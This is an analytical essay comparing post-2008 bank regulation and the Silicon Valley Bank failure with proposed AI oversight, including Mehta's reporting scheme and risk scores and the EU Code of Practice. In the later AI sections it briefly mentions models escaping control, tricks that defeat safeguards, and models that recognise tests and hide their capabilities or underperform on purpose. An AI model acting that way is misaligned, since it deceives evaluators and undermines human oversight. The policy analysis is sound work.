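Her argument does not apply to every international rule. A common leverage ratio would treat all types of asset alike, so it would be less likely to push banks into holding the same assets. In an earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she proposed letting countries depart from the Basel rules after a review by their peers. The peers would monitor the results and disallow any departure that increased systemic risk.

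Charles Goodhart, who had signed the 2001 response, later made the related complaint that the reforms after 2008 ignored how similar the largest banks had become (Goodhart and Wagner, 2012, *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*).

### Testing a simpler ratio

If risk weights hid the danger, a measure without them should have revealed more of it. Haldane and Madouros tested this on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if it went into resolution (an official winding-up or restructuring) or needed government intervention. By that definition, 37 banks failed. They compared how well two pre-crisis measures predicted which banks would fail.

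Failed banks and survivors did not differ significantly in their risk-weighted ratios, but the failed banks had significantly lower leverage ratios. The average gap was 1.2 percentage points, which is large when the ratios were often only a few percent. In a regression that included both measures, each additional percentage point of leverage ratio was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure, while the effect of the risk-weighted ratio was too small to distinguish from zero. The largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above an estimated 7% to guard against failure.

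But Haldane and Madouros found the reverse among about 8,500 US banks, most of them small and regional, of which 442 failed. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio on its own did not. They suggested that risk weights may suit small banks better because their businesses are simpler. Alternatively, since US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, some may have responded by buying riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would pick up.

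The second explanation is the main objection to simple ratios. Under a flat 4% requirement, a bank needs €4 of capital to hold €100 of either government bonds or risky loans, but the loans pay more. The bank therefore has a reason to replace bonds with risky loans, and the ratio becomes a worse guide to its safety.

Some support for this objection is in the speech's own figures. Dividing a bank's leverage ratio by its risk-weighted ratio gives the average weight of its assets:

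(capital ÷ assets) ÷ (capital ÷ weighted assets) = weighted assets ÷ assets

If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio holds assets with higher average risk weights. When Haldane and Madouros included both ratios in the regression for US banks, a higher leverage ratio was associated with more failures. This suggests that banks with higher-weighted assets failed more often despite their extra capital. For ordinary small banks, then, the weights did contain useful information.

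Other studies find a similar split. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators often outperformed complex ones in a cross-country sample of large banks. By contrast, in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted better under some conditions.

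A measure that predicts well may stop doing so once it becomes a target. No international rule required a minimum leverage ratio before 2008, so most large banks outside the United States had little reason to manipulate theirs. Haldane and Madouros accepted this point. They thought their evidence favoured leverage as the main test for the largest banks, but suggested giving more equal weight to the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio, so that a bank could not easily satisfy one by undermining the other.

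### Other explanations of the crisis

Much of the risk was outside the regulated banks. Shadow banking consists of firms and markets that do the work of banks without being subject to bank regulation. Romano cites an estimate that it had about $22 trillion of liabilities in June 2007, before subtracting what its members owed one another. Traditional banks had about $14 trillion. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, collected little information about the shadow sector. Specialised mortgage companies, which state governments regulated, made many of the home loans. Two of the best-known casualties, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were not commercial banks.

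Supervisors also failed to use powers they had. US regulators could have demanded more capital for subprime mortgages without waiting for an international agreement. They noticed the rising defaults, but the Federal Reserve thought subprime lending was too small a part of the economy to cause serious trouble. Politicians of both parties wanted more people on low incomes to own homes, and many central bankers preferred to deal with the damage after a bubble burst rather than burst it themselves.

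Haldane and Madouros suggest that the rules themselves contributed to this failure, because having to monitor many small risks may have led supervisors to overlook potentially life-threatening ones. When UK regulators introduced regular reporting in 1974, a bank's return could have about 150 entries, and one Bank of England official already feared that his colleagues would focus on details and miss the overall picture. By 2012, UK banks were filling in more than 7,500 cells. Their argument is almost exactly the crowding-out claim, but the speech has no records of how supervisors spent their time, and the 2012 figure includes growth after the crisis.

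Banks used securitisation partly to move loans off their books and avoid capital requirements, which helped shadow banking grow. Higher requirements for banks alone might have pushed even more lending out of regulators' sight. The panic also began in short-term funding markets that bank regulation did not cover, which makes it hard to argue that the system would have been safer without bank rules.

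Although risk weights did not cause the housing boom, they let banks build up very large holdings of mortgage securities with very little capital, and they produced capital ratios that gave supervisors no cause for alarm. The Basel case is therefore good evidence that a rule can encourage firms to take the same dangerous risk, but much weaker evidence that paperwork distracted banks from looking for such risks.

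### Shared AI models and missing loss data

AI companies can also share a dependency without any single regulator or customer seeing its full extent. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, study many AI agents running on one underlying model. These agents take actions instead of only making predictions. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that a flaw in the shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce.

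A made-up example shows why. Suppose 100 firms each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, one firm will have a failure on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all the agents share a model and the failure comes from a flaw in it, the average is still one firm a year, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. An inspector who examined any one firm would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

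Shared tests can fail in the same way. If every developer uses the same test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the test misses an important method, every dangerous model may pass. A regulator that standardises tests gets comparable results, as the Basel supervisors did, but risks having every developer miss the same danger. Requiring developers to also run tests of their own choosing would reduce that risk. A common test is easier to correct, though, since someone who finds the gap can fix it for all developers at once.

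Basel gave banks a financial reason to hold the same securities, but companies would use the same AI models even without any AI law, mostly because only a few developers make the best ones.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that AI agents have no equivalent to bank capital. More capital protects a bank's creditors whatever caused the loss, so a regulator can require it without knowing where the next crisis will come from. An AI developer could set aside money for compensation, but that would not reverse any deaths. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, including limits on how many firms depend on one model, works against irreversible harm. This conclusion assumes that no review can stop the irreversible action in time. Their numbers are illustrative, so they show how such a risk could behave but not how large it is.

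The comparison with AI is weakest on data. Banks had decades of records on mortgage defaults but still misjudged the risk, because subprime lending was new and had worked well while house prices rose. Catastrophic AI failures have almost no record. They are closer to what bankers call operational risk, such as a large fraud or a failed computer system. Daníelsson and colleagues said in 2001 that no adequate database of such losses existed, and that even first-class data on rare, high-impact events would be hard to turn into a reliable measure. Anyone who tried to give AI models a risk weight for catastrophe would have less evidence than the rating agencies had.

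In one simulation by Haldane and Madouros, a simple forecasting model beat the correct, more complicated one when both had less than about two years of daily prices to learn from. The correct model needed some 400 years of data to do better. This result might favour simple rules where data is scarce, but Haldane and Madouros could also check their simple ratio against 37 failed banks. Nobody can yet check a simple AI rule, such as a threshold for computing power, against a record of catastrophes.

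## What bank regulators changed after 2008 and what was later loosened

After the crisis, regulators kept the risk weights and added rules to protect the banking system as a whole. In 2010, the Basel Committee agreed on the Basel III standards, which included an international leverage ratio and several macroprudential tools. In the United States, Congress and the regulators have since loosened some of these rules, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 started a long argument about whether that was a mistake.

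### Tools for the whole system

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up while lending is booming and can use when the boom ends. Regulators set it with the help of the credit-to-GDP gap, which is total lending to households and companies as a percentage of GDP, minus its long-run trend. Under the reference rule in the Basel Committee's 2010 guidance, the buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets if the gap is 10 points or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

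buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If lending is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the formula sets the buffer at 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €200 billion of these assets then needs another €2.5 billion of capital. If a recession cuts GDP by 5% and lending stays the same, lending rises to about 168% of GDP and the gap to over 14 points. The formula then gives the full 2.5%, just when banks should be using up their buffers. The Basel Committee therefore treats the formula as a starting point and leaves the decision to national regulators.

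Surcharges make a bank hold more capital if its failure would badly damage others. The Basel Committee scores the largest banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links with other institutions, and how hard it would be to replace their services. The highest scorers must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The surcharge depends on the bank's place in the financial system, unlike a risk weight. But supervisors have based much of the score on year-end figures, and some banks shrink certain activities in December and expand them again in January.

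In a stress test, the regulator imagines a severe recession and calculates how much capital each large bank would have left. Because every bank faces the same scenario, the test can reveal losses that many would suffer together, but it can also miss a danger at all of them if the scenario leaves it out. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 had short-term interest rates staying near zero, shortly before actual rates rose steeply.

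Making the tests more predictable could worsen this. In testimony to the Senate, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described a proposal to publish the test models and scenarios and make capital requirements less volatile. Campbell (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was close to finalising the changes in September. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it also lets banks look for assets whose losses the models underestimate.

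Resolution plans, or living wills, set out how the authorities could wind up a large bank without a public rescue or a panic. Writing one can reveal, for instance, that a bank's foreign branches all depend on one computer centre. In 2016 US regulators rejected the plans of five of the country's eight most important banks.

### How the tools have performed

The largest US banks had core capital of about 5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 and about 12% by the end of 2019. In March 2020 the pandemic closed much of the world economy and investors rushed to turn their assets into cash, yet no large bank failed. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending. The United States could not make a similar cut because it had never raised its buffer above zero.

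The tools were only part of the reason banks held up. Within weeks, the Federal Reserve bought hundreds of billions of dollars of government bonds, and governments supported wages and guaranteed loans, which spared banks many of the losses that would have tested their capital. The Basel Committee concluded in 2021 that higher capital had helped banks absorb the shock, but also found that banks with little capital above their requirements tended to lend less, which suggests that some were reluctant to use their buffers. Much of the panic hit money-market funds and bond markets, which bank capital rules did not cover.

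Credit Suisse was on the international list of systemically important banks, had a resolution plan and reported more capital than the rules required. When its customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees, instead of using the plan.

Being on such a list might even help a bank if lenders take it as a promise of rescue and charge less interest. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, used 42 statistical models to compare borrowing costs at large and smaller banks. Large banks borrowed more cheaply in all 42 models for 2008 and 2009, but smaller banks did in more than half of the models for 2011 to 2013. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded in 2021 that large banks' advantage had shrunk since the crisis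 but not disappeared. The discount was largest before the official list existed, so it probably comes more from the banks' size and the expectation of rescue than from being listed.

Outside banking, companies have treated the label as a burden. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up of the main US financial regulators, can place other financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision if their distress could threaten the system. It designated four after the crisis. The insurer MetLife challenged its designation in court and won in 2016, GE Capital shrank until the council released it, and by the end of 2018 none of the four remained designated. Policy on new designations has since changed with the government. As Mehta notes, the council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed in March 2026 to reverse part of that.

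### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest standards until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could decide which standards to keep for banks above $100 billion, and in 2019 it relaxed many of them, a policy known as tailoring. The eight most important US banks still had to meet the full set.

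Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. As money poured into start-ups, its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. These carried little risk of default, so regulators gave them very low risk weights, but their value falls when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year and costs $100 is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%.

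The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had raised them above 4% by the end of the year. Accounting rules let SVB value most of its bonds at roughly what it had paid because it planned to hold them until they matured, so its reported capital looked healthy. The unrecorded losses eventually exceeded that capital, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). SVB could hold the bonds to maturity only if its depositors kept their money in the bank, but 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to start-ups that shared the same investors.

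When SVB's model showed that higher rates would hurt the bank's income, its managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay. This lowered the reported risk, although the bank's bonds were the same. The managers also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose.

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The findings covered its plans for a cash shortage, its board and its internal audit. Since 2020, examiners had seen weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a finding about them until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement that they never delivered, as bankregblog points out in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

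On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bond sales and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. By comparison, depositors at Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, withdrew about $17 billion over ten days in 2008. Regulators closed SVB on 10 March, and the government then protected all its deposits, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit.

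The older rules would probably have helped. The Federal Reserve estimated that under the pre-2019 liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required cash and easily sold assets in December 2022, and 17% short in February 2023. According to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Federal Reserve thought that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would likely have made the bank more resilient. An earlier stress test would have helped less. Tailoring delayed SVB's first test until 2024, but a 2022 test would have assumed low interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

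### The dispute over process

Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision. The review put the main blame on SVB's directors and managers. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to get it to fix the ones they found. It blamed tailoring and a change in the tone of supervision for lowering standards and making examiners less assertive. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

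Critics instead took the 31 findings as evidence that examiners had spent too much time on committees, policies and documents and too little on the bonds and deposits that could cause the bank to fail. In a Federal Reserve speech, Bowman said that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The critics' argument is the crowding-out claim applied to supervisors. The late finding on interest rates gives it some support, since examiners had already issued many others by then.

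Bowman's view shaped new instructions to examiners, the *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. Aiken and Williams (2025) sent it to staff in October 2025, and the Federal Reserve published it in November. Under these principles, examiners should prioritize material financial risks and not be distracted by paperwork that poses no material risk to the bank. They should describe each problem specifically enough that an ordinary person can understand what is wrong and what would fix it. If a bank's internal audit is satisfactory, they should rely on its finding that the bank has fixed a problem. In the Federal Reserve (2025) announcement, Bowman described this as "sharpening" the focus of supervision, not narrowing it.

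In February 2025 Barr rejected the argument that supervisors had neglected the fundamentals at SVB, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Barr urges banking regulators to keep pushing for reforms* (2025). On the day the principles came out, Barr (2025) defended a broader approach in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*. SVB is a good argument for his side. In May 2022, examiners criticised its board's oversight and its risk management, and for much of that year it had no working chief risk officer. These findings were about process, and they explain fairly well why nobody at the bank dealt with the bonds.

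A third explanation came from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve hired it for a new review because the earlier one had been fast and limited in scope, according to the Fed's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Bowman (2026) presented the first results in September, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, Starling found that staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. They held back because they thought doing nothing was personally safer than acting and being wrong, and because it was unclear who could decide. Starling found that tailoring had not caused the delay.

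The phrase "knew, or should have known" covers two different problems. Less paperwork would not have helped much where examiners knew about the bonds, since they had not been distracted from them, but examiners who only should have known may well have been looking elsewhere. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report, so outsiders can't tell how many staff were in each group. A proper test of crowding out would also need a count of the hours examiners spent on process and on financial risk, and none of the reviews has published one.

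Starling's account overlaps with Barr's more than the politics suggests, since both describe examiners who saw trouble but were slow to act. Barr's review attributed this partly to pressure from above for more proof, while Starling attributed it to a long-standing culture. Even if tailoring did not cause the examiners' delay, it could still have contributed to the failure by weakening the bank.

Starling's independence is in dispute. Senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the firm appeared to have deep ties to Randal Quarles, the former vice chair who designed the 2019 changes. Bowman had voted for those changes as a governor. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the results an attempt to rewrite history. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary findings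 as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, still blames decisions by the Federal Reserve's board.

The new principles are in tension with some of Starling's findings. Starling listed SVB's poor preparation for emergency borrowing from the Federal Reserve among the causes of its failure, but the 2025 principles stop examiners from requiring banks to place assets with the Federal Reserve ahead of time as a condition of such borrowing. Examiners who fear being wrong may also find it harder to act once each criticism must meet a higher standard. The Federal Reserve has responded to that fear by requiring monthly reports to senior officials on any matter where examiners were unsure whether to act.

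Another change matters more for risks that banks share, because it limits horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same activity at several banks at once. Under the 2025 principles, the Federal Reserve runs these reviews of large banks only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. The reviews take a lot of staff time, but they are one of the few ways for an examiner to notice that several banks have taken the same risk.

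Changes to the rating rules have also made large banks look better managed. Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) reports that 23 of 36 large banking companies were rated less than well managed at the end of 2024, and 17 by the autumn of 2025. The new rules cut the number to an estimated 10, so about seven companies got better ratings without having to change anything. The old ratings may have been too harsh, but the drop from 17 to 10 is not evidence of better management.

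Loosening continued through 2026. The Federal Reserve revised its principles in April and again in September. The April version explicitly aimed to identify significant threats as early as possible, according to Orrick (2026). In August, two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued final rules that also direct examiners to material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In October, the Federal Reserve was planning to raise the bank size at which tougher standards begin, according to Berry (2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). It has also cut its supervision division by about 30%.

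Barr calls this the most significant wave of bank deregulation since the 2008 crisis, according to Lofchie's *FRB Governor Decries Bank Deregulation and Weakened Supervision*. In *Supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) told Congress in June that the banking system was sound and that banks reported strong capital ratios, but SVB had also reported a strong ratio.

### Mehta's proposal for AI

In July 2026, Mehta proposed applying the post-2008 tools to AI. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies for research, testing and production. These models are often more capable than the ones on sale, and few rules apply to them.

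One half of the plan is a reporting channel. Developers' test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators would report to a government coordinator on dangerous capabilities, signs of a model escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in its behaviour. The coordinator would rank the reports and pass each to a group of specialists independent of the developer concerned. Each group would have plans ready, such as cutting a model off from the network. This is meant to prevent a failure like the one at SVB, where people found a danger but nobody acted on it in time.

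The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see. It would raise an alarm if the same trick defeated the safeguards of two developers' models within one reporting period. It would track what developers have in common, including training data, cloud providers and safety tests.

For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do the technical work. Neither can currently require companies to report AI incidents, so the plan would begin as a voluntary pilot.

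The other half of the plan uses three scores to decide how strict the controls on each model should be.

- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computation used in training by a score for autonomy and a score for reach, each between 0 and 1.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who work for the developer or have limited access to the model.
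- The Alignment Robustness Score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

Mehta works through an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company.

| Score | Calculation | Model X | Limit for the top risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-Risk, best estimate | 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 | Top tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
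| Compute-at-Risk, cautious estimate | 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Top tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Red-Team Hours | 360 internal + 196 contracted + 32 government | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness Score | Standard set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The coordinator uses the cautious estimate, so a developer that reveals little about its model gets a worse score. Model X therefore enters the top tier and misses both other limits. The company has to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the production software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools in the meantime.

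Mehta also borrows the surcharge and the countercyclical buffer. A developer whose failure or compromise would affect much of the AI ecosystem would count as a "Systemically Important AI Institution" and face stricter requirements across all its models. Controls would tighten when capabilities across the industry rose quickly and relax when progress slowed. The coordinator would use an index as a guide rather than a binding rule, as bank regulators do with the credit-to-GDP gap.

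Mehta lists seven ways the plan could fail, with remedies for each.

| Failure | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Companies capture the regulator | Waiting periods before officials join developers; technical staff in government |
| The government misuses its power over developers | Legal limits on using the data; court review; expiry dates |
| Only large developers can afford to comply | Lighter duties for small ones; free compliance tools |
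| Some countries don't take part | Shared minimum standards; links to export controls |
| Useful research slows down or goes underground | Rules for only the most advanced projects; cost-benefit reviews |
| Developers race to pass a milestone before controls tighten | Gradual increases based on past data; penalties for false reports |
| Developers improve their scores without reducing the risk | Standard scoring tables; outside audits |

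### Whether the scores could repeat the faults of risk weights

Mehta takes the last of these failures most seriously and copies a remedy from banking. Under the final Basel III rules, a bank can't use its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Under Mehta's proposal, a developer would have to publish its own Compute-at-Risk figure next to one from a standard table. This would expose a developer that, like SVB, changed its assumptions to lower its reported risk. It would not help if the table were wrong, as the risk weights for mortgage securities were.

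The plan handles uncertainty better than Basel II did. Under Basel II, banks could get a low capital requirement for a new kind of security with a short history, whereas Mehta's cautious estimate leads to stricter controls on a poorly understood model.

The hours score gives weight to who did the testing and how much access they had, but not to what they were looking for, a fault that bears directly on crowding out. An hour spent getting a model to swear counts as much as an hour spent checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Model X needs 412 more weighted hours, which its developer's own staff could supply with about 1,370 hours of the easiest tests available. Mehta suggests giving less credit for repeated tests, which would help, but a developer could still run a thousand different tests for minor faults. The score does usefully reward access, since giving the outside testers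 full access would raise it from 588 to 720 without extra hours.

The robustness score could hide rare disasters in an average. Suppose it is the share of 10,000 tests in which the model behaves safely. A model with trivial lapses in 3,000 tests would score 0.70 and fail, while one that helped plan a mass killing in ten tests would score 0.999. Value at risk had the same flaw, since it did not measure how bad the worst days were. Mehta provides a partial safeguard. A model that crosses a declared danger threshold in a test would immediately face tighter controls, whatever its other scores. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for, and some models can recognise a test and hide their capabilities.

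Compute-at-Risk can also change when the model itself has not, because Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If another company released a system 1.4 times as autonomous as the previous leader, and the scale is proportional, Model X's cautious autonomy score would fall from 0.85 to about 0.61 and its Compute-at-Risk to about 4.6 × 10^25. Model X would leave the top tier although it is as dangerous as before. If all developers' models became more autonomous together, their scores would not rise. The index for the whole industry is based partly on these scores and partly on capability tests, so it could also miss some of the increase. Measuring autonomy and reach on a fixed scale would avoid this problem.

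Like the risk weights, the three scores ignore correlations. Ten companies running copies of one model would get the same total as ten companies running unrelated models. Mehta leaves this problem to the reporting channel, which includes alarms for shared weaknesses, but acknowledges that the measurements the channel needs do not yet exist. Bank supervisors needed decades of compulsory reporting before they could measure the links between banks. A voluntary pilot would start with far less information, and the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

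Mehta concedes that the plan might look rigorous because it borrows banking's tools, yet lack the conditions that make them work. There are no audited accounts of an AI model's capabilities, no market price for its risk, and no central bank to step in if the controls fail. Mehta proposes treating the scores as provisional and testing them in exercises, for example by staging the theft of a model and timing the response. Such exercises could test whether warnings reach people who act on them faster than they did at SVB, but not whether a high score predicts a catastrophe.

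## What the EU Code of Practice requires on catastrophic risk

Mehta's scores are a proposal, but the EU Code of Practice already gives developers of the most capable models sold in the EU a detailed procedure for catastrophic risks. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, reproduces the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting.

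The chapter is the strongest counterexample to the crowding-out claim. Like many AI rules, it offers companies legal certainty, but nearly all the work it requires concerns rare and severe harm. Whether that work makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how much of it can change what developers do and on who checks the result.

### One model from framework to release

A developer training a model more capable than any it has sold before needs a Safety and Security Framework, which is its general procedure for managing risk. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into risk tiers, describes the safeguards each tier will require, and estimates when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The developer must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising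 it.

During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance after a certain amount of computation. Before release it must complete a full assessment, which always includes four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where the model makes such weapons much easier to build or use, or makes an attack much worse.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
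- Cyber offence, where the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks by listing possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then decides which of them arise from the model's advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely.

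For each risk it identifies, the developer must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using methods at least as good as a relevant attacker's, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most tests. They must also explore the model freely for unexpected behaviour, which gives some protection against the narrow focus that preceded Three Mile Island. The final estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", so the developer does not have to put a number on the chance of a catastrophe.

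Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. A new frontier model can hardly qualify, because it would have to score no higher than the older model on the relevant tests, apart from negligible or minor differences. The second, which is easier to use, covers a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

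If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed. It has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards such as filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and assess the risk again. It must also protect the model from theft by outside attackers, including a team of about ten skilled hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The developer has to decide whether to plan for intelligence services too, which could easily mount a stronger attack.

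The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases the model. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. It includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can meet the deadline with a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

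After release, the developer must watch how people use the model and report serious incidents. It must also give outside researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Who sets the acceptable level

Under the Code, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. For the four risks that developers must assess, the Code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. It also requires a safety margin. It gives no figure for any of these.

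An invented example shows how much this leaves open. A developer measures what share of a dangerous laboratory procedure novices can complete with the model's help. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once the result plus a safety margin reaches 50%.

| How the developer ran the test | Result | Margin | Total | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 38% | 5 points | 43% | No |
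| Better prompts and extra tools | 44% | 5 points | 49% | No |
| Better prompts and extra tools | 44% | 10 points | 54% | Yes |

If the threshold were 40%, the developer would need stronger safeguards in all three cases. The model is the same in each case, and the developer chose the threshold, the margin and how hard to test. The Code requires state-of-the-art testing methods, so relying on ordinary prompts would breach it. The threshold and margin only have to be "appropriate", and the developer has to justify them to the AI Office.

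Basel II gave banks less freedom than the Code gives AI developers, because regulators set the minimum capital ratio even for banks that used their own models. AI regulators had no agreed number to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A common threshold set in 2025 could also have been wrong for every developer at once, as the risk weights for mortgage securities were for banks. Letting each developer choose avoids that problem, but a developer under commercial pressure can choose a convenient threshold, or raise it when a model gets close.

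The AI Office should at least be able to see this happening. Whenever a developer changes its framework, it must record how and why, and send the office the new version. A developer that changed its assumptions to make a risk look smaller, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did, would have to explain the change to the office. The explanation is useful only if somebody there has time to question it.

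The exception for similarly safe models could allow a slower drift in capability. Developers may ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and the Code does not clearly prohibit them from using each new model as the reference for the next. If ten successive models each scored 2% higher on a test than the one before, the last would score about 22% higher than the original. The developer would have to notice the cumulative increase.

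### Duties that change decisions

Some of the Code's duties can stop or alter a release, and others only produce information that someone might act on later.

| Duty | Effect on the model | Who judges whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Do not proceed while the risk is unacceptable | Delays, restricts or stops it | The developer |
| Add safeguards and security | Changes what it does, or who can use or steal it | The developer |
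| Test for the four risks | May reveal a reason to stop | The developer, with outside evaluators if it finds qualified ones |
| Give risk staff enough people, money and computing power | May make the tests better | The developer's management |
| Send the framework and Model Report | None directly | The AI Office, often after release |
| Keep records of tests, safeguards and key decisions | None directly | The AI Office, if it asks for them |

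Developers mainly judge their own compliance with the duties that most constrain a model, so the company that hopes to sell a dangerous model normally makes the first decision about it. The AI Office can challenge the company's judgements afterwards, and under the AI Act it can test a model, have it taken off the market or fine the company.

The paperwork burdens safety work less than it might seem, because much of the Model Report consists of test results for rare dangers, which a developer can't honestly provide without doing the tests. In the earlier model of divided effort, documentation and the search for rare failures are largely complements here.

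If the Code crowds out any work, it is more likely to be work on catastrophes the Code doesn't name. A specialist preparing evidence on biological weapons can't spend that time investigating how thousands of AI agents might fail together. The Code mentions collusion between models and the concentration of power, but only as things for a developer to consider when looking for further risks. The developer can decide that they don't meet the definition and do no more. The compulsory open-ended testing helps, but it covers one model at a time and would probably miss dangers that arise between developers.

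### How the text changed

The Commission appointed independent experts in autumn 2024 to lead the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks on the main list | The present four, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination | The present four | The present four, plus a compulsory search for others |
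| Outside evaluation | Independent experts assess risks and safeguards, in ways left fairly open | Outsiders assess the risks, with exceptions | Outsiders test the model, with exceptions |
| Publication | Frameworks and reports, with sensitive parts removed | Information the public needs, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |

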